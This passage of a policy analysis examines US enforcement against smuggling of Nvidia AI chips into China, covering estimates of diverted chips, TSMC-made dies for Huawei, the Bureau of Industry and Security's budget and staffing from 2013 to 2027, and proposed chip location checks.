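Nvidia's position changed between 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. According to the Supermicro indictment, $510 million of servers with Nvidia chips had gone to China in the weeks before. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

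Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, did not accept that Nvidia was at fault and wrote that he believed it "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them. He said no company could stop smuggling alone, and pointed to a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and software called Fleet Intelligence that helps detect smuggled chips. His denial is narrow, because Nvidia could have checked its buyers poorly and still not have believed that any of them were smugglers. In October, Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had found gaps in those checks.

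Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Huang said he had not believed the company was diverting the chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed diverted them, and that the Justice Department was also investigating.

### How many chips reached China

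No agency publishes a count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide partly because the center had to rely largely on public reports about traders and deals. In July 2025, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to conclude that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. That figure covers only the trade its reporters could trace.

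The court cases involve at most about 43,000 chips, by a rough estimate. Hsu's order works out at about $23,000 a chip. At that price, the $510 million in the Supermicro case would buy about 22,000 chips and the $300 million in the Lui case about 13,000. The true numbers for those two cases are probably lower, because servers contain other expensive parts and newer chips cost more. The rest of the total comes from the Houston and Florida chips and the 74 servers in the Taiwan case, at the usual eight chips each.

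That is nearly a third of the think tank's middle estimate, but it doesn't show that enforcers catch a third of smuggled chips, because the estimate covers only 2024 and much of the trade in these cases took place in 2025. Most of the 43,000 also rests on allegations, and the number could be three times as high if everything Company-1 bought went to China. The think tank's range is wide too. The 43,000 is over four times its low end and perhaps a tenth of its high end.

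More importantly, a prosecution often comes after the chips have been smuggled out. The goods that agents stopped in Florida and seized in Houston amount to fewer than 2,500 chips at the same price, even if all the seized money is counted as chips. The Supermicro servers had allegedly reached China before anyone inspected the warehouse. The prosecutions may have deterred other smugglers or broken up networks that would have sent more, but these figures cannot measure that.

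The cases make the low end of the range look implausible for 2025. If prosecutors are right, one group may have diverted more than 10,000 chips in a few weeks. China also obtained chips legally. In one quarter of 2026, Nvidia's licensed sales of H200-generation chips were worth nearly as much as Company-1 spent in two years. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Whether those deals were illegal depends on who received the chips and when.

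### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

During Raimondo's term, Huawei obtained a larger number of processors without smuggling any finished American chips, by getting them from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. Since 2020, US rules had required foreign factories using American equipment to get a licence before making chips for Huawei. But Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, was not on the Entity List, and TSMC filled its orders. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits.

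CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies for Huawei. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two dies, so they could have made about a million processors before losses in assembly. These processors are slower than Nvidia's best chips, but a million is about seven times one think tank's middle estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2024.

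More agents in Malaysia or Singapore would not have found these dies. TSMC was better placed to notice, because it had Sophgo's design and could have asked why a little-known customer needed so many large AI processors. In January 2025, in Raimondo's last days in office, BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List and changed the rules for chip factories, which now have to presume that an advanced processor is above the export control threshold unless an approved designer or packaging company attests that it is below. The change put much of the checking on manufacturers, though BIS still needs technical staff to decide whom to approve and to investigate false assurances.

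## Whether enforcement lacked money

At the Reagan forum in December 2023, Raimondo said BIS had the same budget and the same number of people as a decade earlier. Both claims were wrong for the bureau as a whole. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that BIS's funding slightly more than doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, rising by $97 million to $191 million. Its funded posts rose from 403 to 585.

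### Budget, staff and workload, 2013 to 2024

Inflation accounts for about a third of the increase. In 2024 dollars, BIS's funding grew by $66 million, or 52%. The 2013 starting figure was also low, because Congress rescinded (took back) $8.2 million it had granted.

Much of the new money went to the office that BIS set up in fiscal year 2022 to guard against risky foreign technology, which is separate from export controls. The office took $26 million of the $50 million increase that BIS received for fiscal year 2023, and 104 of the 182 posts added since 2013. Raimondo later itemised $36 million for it. Export Administration, the licensing arm, had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while Export Enforcement grew by 44%, from 171 posts to 247. Raimondo's claim was therefore true of the licensing staff but wrong about the enforcement staff, whom she most wanted to fund.

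She also said that licence requests had doubled. According to GAO, BIS processed 24,782 applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, a rise of 53%. Staffing did not grow, so the number of applications for each post in the licensing arm still rose from 114 to about 174.

The enforcement arm's output grew between 2013 and 2023, but that doesn't show it had enough staff. End-use checks rose by 46%, about as fast as the number of staff. A combined count of criminal and civil cases and preventive steps, such as detaining shipments and sending warning letters, rose by 32%. These figures count only the work that was done. If BIS had too few people to inspect suspicious buyers, it would have inspected fewer of them, and the ratio of checks to staff need not have fallen. The work had probably become harder too. BIS took over controls on many firearms from the State Department in 2020, and after 2022 it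 had to trace goods bound for Russia and chips bound for China through other countries.

BIS could not show how many people it needed. It last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning the plan in its budget requests after fiscal year 2017. Officials could not tell GAO what had become of it, because the employees who had worked on it had left. In a March 2024 assessment, three months after Raimondo's speech, the Commerce Department called for more enforcement staff and technical experts, but BIS did not give GAO the model behind the numbers. At the end of fiscal year 2024, BIS also had 52 vacant posts that Congress had already funded, 19 of them in enforcement.

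### Requests and enacted budgets

Congress gave BIS less than the president requested in each of the three budgets it completed after Raimondo began her appeal.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $222.4 million | $191 million enacted, the same as for 2023 |
| 2025 | $223.4 million | House bill about $187 million; $191 million enacted, of which the White House withheld $20 million |
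| 2026 | $303 million | House bill $303 million; $235 million enacted |
| 2027 | $450 million | House bill $450 million; Senate bill $414.2 million; nothing enacted by early December 2026 |

Raimondo's request for 2025, the first after she promised a "big budget ask", was about the same size as the previous one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* sought 26 new posts, only seven of them in enforcement. Six of the seven were to keep export control officers in Finland and Taiwan and send more to Central and South America. None were for Malaysia or Thailand, which prosecutors later identified as routes for smuggled AI chips. The request may have been so small because of legal limits on federal spending, such as those in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. BIS officials told GAO that they often cut their requests substantially because of such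 limits.

House Republicans then proposed giving BIS $36.7 million less than she had requested, which would have cut its existing budget. McCaul, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, had said BIS was understaffed, but his colleagues on the Appropriations Committee wrote the bill. According to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter, Raimondo warned at a House hearing that the cuts to her department would undermine its work against illegal Chinese acquisition of American technology.

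Congress never passed that bill. In March 2025 it funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year at roughly the existing level, and labelled $20 million of BIS's money as emergency spending, which BIS could use only if the president agreed to the label. On 24 March the White House budget office withheld the $20 million along with other emergency funds. This would leave BIS with $171 million, 10.5% less than the year before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could See 10.5% Funding Cut in FY 2025, Senator Says* (2025). Democratic senators called the decision illegal in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), because the law required the president to accept all of the emergency money or none of it. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, also challenged the decision (Washington Trade & Tariff Letter, *BIS Budget Cuts Draw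 Further Fire*).

Less than two months later, the same administration asked Congress for $303 million for 2026, which would have been the largest increase in the bureau's history. The House committee's bill matched the request, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The final law, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2026, provided $235 million, $68 million less than the administration had requested but about $12 million more than Raimondo's largest request.

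The administration asked for $450 million for BIS for 2027. Easterling (2026), in *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027*, lists 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and help prosecute cases, 40 export control officers abroad and 38 engineers. The House Appropriations Committee approved the full amount on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). That vote covered the whole bill, including deep cuts elsewhere, so it is weak evidence of how many members opposed the money for BIS. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which was still a committee draft on 12 November, gives BIS $414.2 million.

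The government has been running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a Republican member of the Senate Appropriations Committee who expected another stopgap until February or March. Unless Congress makes an exception for BIS, the bureau will have to keep spending at about the 2026 rate and probably can't hire most of the new agents before spring.

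### The Trump administration's case

Kessler told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that a larger budget was a matter of national security in the global AI race, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Raimondo had said much the same, but her last request sought only seven new enforcement posts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* sought 226, on the grounds that each agent was handling an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads, far more than at comparable agencies. This is better evidence of a shortage of agents than the number of licence applications. But the request did not name the comparable agencies, and a case can range from a false shipping form to a plot involving thousands of servers.

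Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that BIS enforcement was "spread too thin" and that its enforcement arm should be "orders of magnitude larger". He wanted to increase the arm's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its posts from 299 to 669. Both would less than triple, while a single order of magnitude would be a tenfold increase.

Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as commerce secretary, told House appropriators in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves, because BIS fines the companies they catch and brings in "way, way more revenue". Raimondo had not made this argument. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) put the cost of 290 agents and 23 support specialists at nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 a person.

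On average, the sums support him. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* puts civil and criminal penalties at $324 million in 2025, more than three times the enforcement arm's budget of $86 million in fiscal year 2024. But more agents wouldn't necessarily bring in proportionally more. Penalties rose to that level from $16 million in 2024 before Congress gave the bureau any more money, and 2024 was an unusually low year. In 2023, under Raimondo, Seagate's fine alone was $300 million. A few cases also make up most of the total. Cadence accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025.

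Lutnick's argument could also lead BIS to the wrong targets. If BIS judged agents by the revenue they produced, the agents would have reason to pursue companies that can pay large penalties, such as Cadence, and ignore smugglers with few assets. Stopping a shipment of chips can be worth the cost of the agents even if the government collects nothing.

### Changes that did not need a larger budget

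The House Republicans who answered Raimondo in December 2023 said political will mattered more than money. What happened in 2025 partly supports them, because BIS changed several practices before its budget rose. In the last nine months of that year, it granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List. Under President Biden it had granted more than 2,100, or more than 500 a year, mostly for sales to SMIC and Huawei. Refusing these licences met one of the Republicans' main demands and did not require hundreds of new agents.

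BIS also completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025, 22% more than in 2023. However, all but 54 took place after the goods had shipped, and the total again covers every kind of controlled product.

Yet the same administration suspended a rule the Republicans had wanted. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, applying the half-ownership test that Estevez had rejected under Raimondo. Less than two months later BIS suspended the rule until November 2026 because of trade negotiations with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A letter to President Trump released by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2025) said the decision would make it "far more difficult" to stop the diversion of American chips. BIS had already written the rule, so lack of money could not have been the reason for suspending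 it.

Additions to the Entity List also slowed and then stopped. BIS added 465 parties in fiscal year 2023 and 142 in 2025, but Miller & Chevalier found none in the first half of 2026. The trade truce may explain this as well. BIS now grants few licences to listed companies, but that doesn't restrict companies it has yet to list. For AI chips, the list matters most outside China, where a newly discovered front company may be able to buy controlled goods without a licence until BIS lists it.

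### Staff losses and slow licences

BIS lost most of its senior leaders to forced "early retirement" in the administration's first two months, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2025). Kessler reportedly warned staff that further cuts were possible. The administration soon asked for hundreds of new posts, so it evidently did not think BIS was overstaffed. But new agents cannot quickly replace experienced officials who know how to build a case or write a complicated rule.

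BIS says it is now hiring, and its annual report describes a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel in 2026. Kessler's figure of 299 enforcement posts is 52 more than in 2024. He also counted 25 enforcement officials overseas, compared with eleven export control officers in April 2024, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs. It is too early to judge the results, because Congress provided the extra $44 million only in January 2026. Agents hired with that money could have had little to do with the Supermicro indictment two months later.

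Exporters have complained more about licences. Miller & Chevalier reported that BIS became slower to process applications and less willing to engage with the public, partly because of staff turnover. BIS replies that applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, against 60 in 2024, which was well within the legal benchmark of 90 days despite a 43-day government shutdown. It also says it answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 4,800 more than the year before. But BIS processed only about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in fiscal year 2023.

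The 2027 request would do little for licensing, the part of BIS that had not grown in a decade. The law firm Sheppard Mullin observed in *More Guards, No Guides* that almost all of the increase would go to enforcement and not to licensing support. The 38 engineers would work in the licensing arm, but mainly on technical assessments for enforcement cases. This leaves a gap in licensing support, because the November 2026 rule requires licences for AI chip sales to five more countries.

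Some licensing problems have more to do with management than with staffing. BIS checks the background of certain foreign buyers and stores its findings on a classified website, separate from the system in which other departments review applications. Energy Department officials told GAO that they did not always know such a report existed. Officials at the reviewing departments said they sometimes recommended denying a licence simply to start the dispute process, in which BIS would have to share more information. The Defense Department also said that BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences without consulting it. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or did not apply. Better computer systems would help BIS share information, and it requested $3.5 million to start modernising them in 2025, but avoiding the dispute over conditions required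 only that BIS consult the other departments.

Managers also decide which cases agents pursue. The first ten people on BIS's list of criminal sentences for fiscal year 2025 included two who had sent firearms to Mexico, one who had filed false papers for a stolen-vehicle smuggling operation, and one who had sent drones to Mexico to help drug smugglers. None of the ten cases involved AI chips. Some of the crimes were serious, and all ten sentences came before President Trump took office, but the list shows that a bigger enforcement budget would not necessarily put more investigators on chip cases.

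### Cheaper ways to help enforcement

BIS can sometimes make enforcement easier by explaining its own rules. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed on the books long after BIS stopped enforcing it, which made it harder for exporters to know what still applied. In May 2026 BIS reminded them that the older controls remained in force. Under those controls, a seller needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary in another country. The reminder added no new restriction, but a seller who ignored it would find it harder to claim confusion. BIS could have issued it a year earlier at almost no cost. It would not have stopped buyers that hid their Chinese owners, because investigators have to find those.

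Larger fines also cost little to impose. Lutnick told exporters in March 2025 to expect a significant increase, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter (2025), and BIS delivered one within months. But Applied Materials' penalty was already the legal maximum, so only Congress could allow a higher one for the same violations. BIS also has to discover a violation before it can fine anyone.

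Chip location checks might help officials discover smuggled chips. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton proposed requiring them. In one common design, a computer at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies using a secret key stored in its hardware. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. For example, a chip that answers a computer in Kuala Lumpur within a few thousandths of a second cannot be in Shanghai.

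Such a check could have exposed the alleged Supermicro scheme much sooner than an inspection, because the dummy servers could not have produced the replies. BIS could check thousands of chips at once and repeat the test weekly. But a smuggler could disconnect the chips or try to extract their keys, and some legitimate customers keep their data centres off the internet for security. A missing reply would therefore be a warning sign that someone would have to investigate.

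In Malaysia or Thailand, that would still require an officer to visit, local authorities willing to help and, if the chips were missing, agents to trace them. Location checks would let BIS use its officers far more efficiently. But they could also reveal diversions that BIS now doesn't learn about, which would increase the need for investigators, at least at first.
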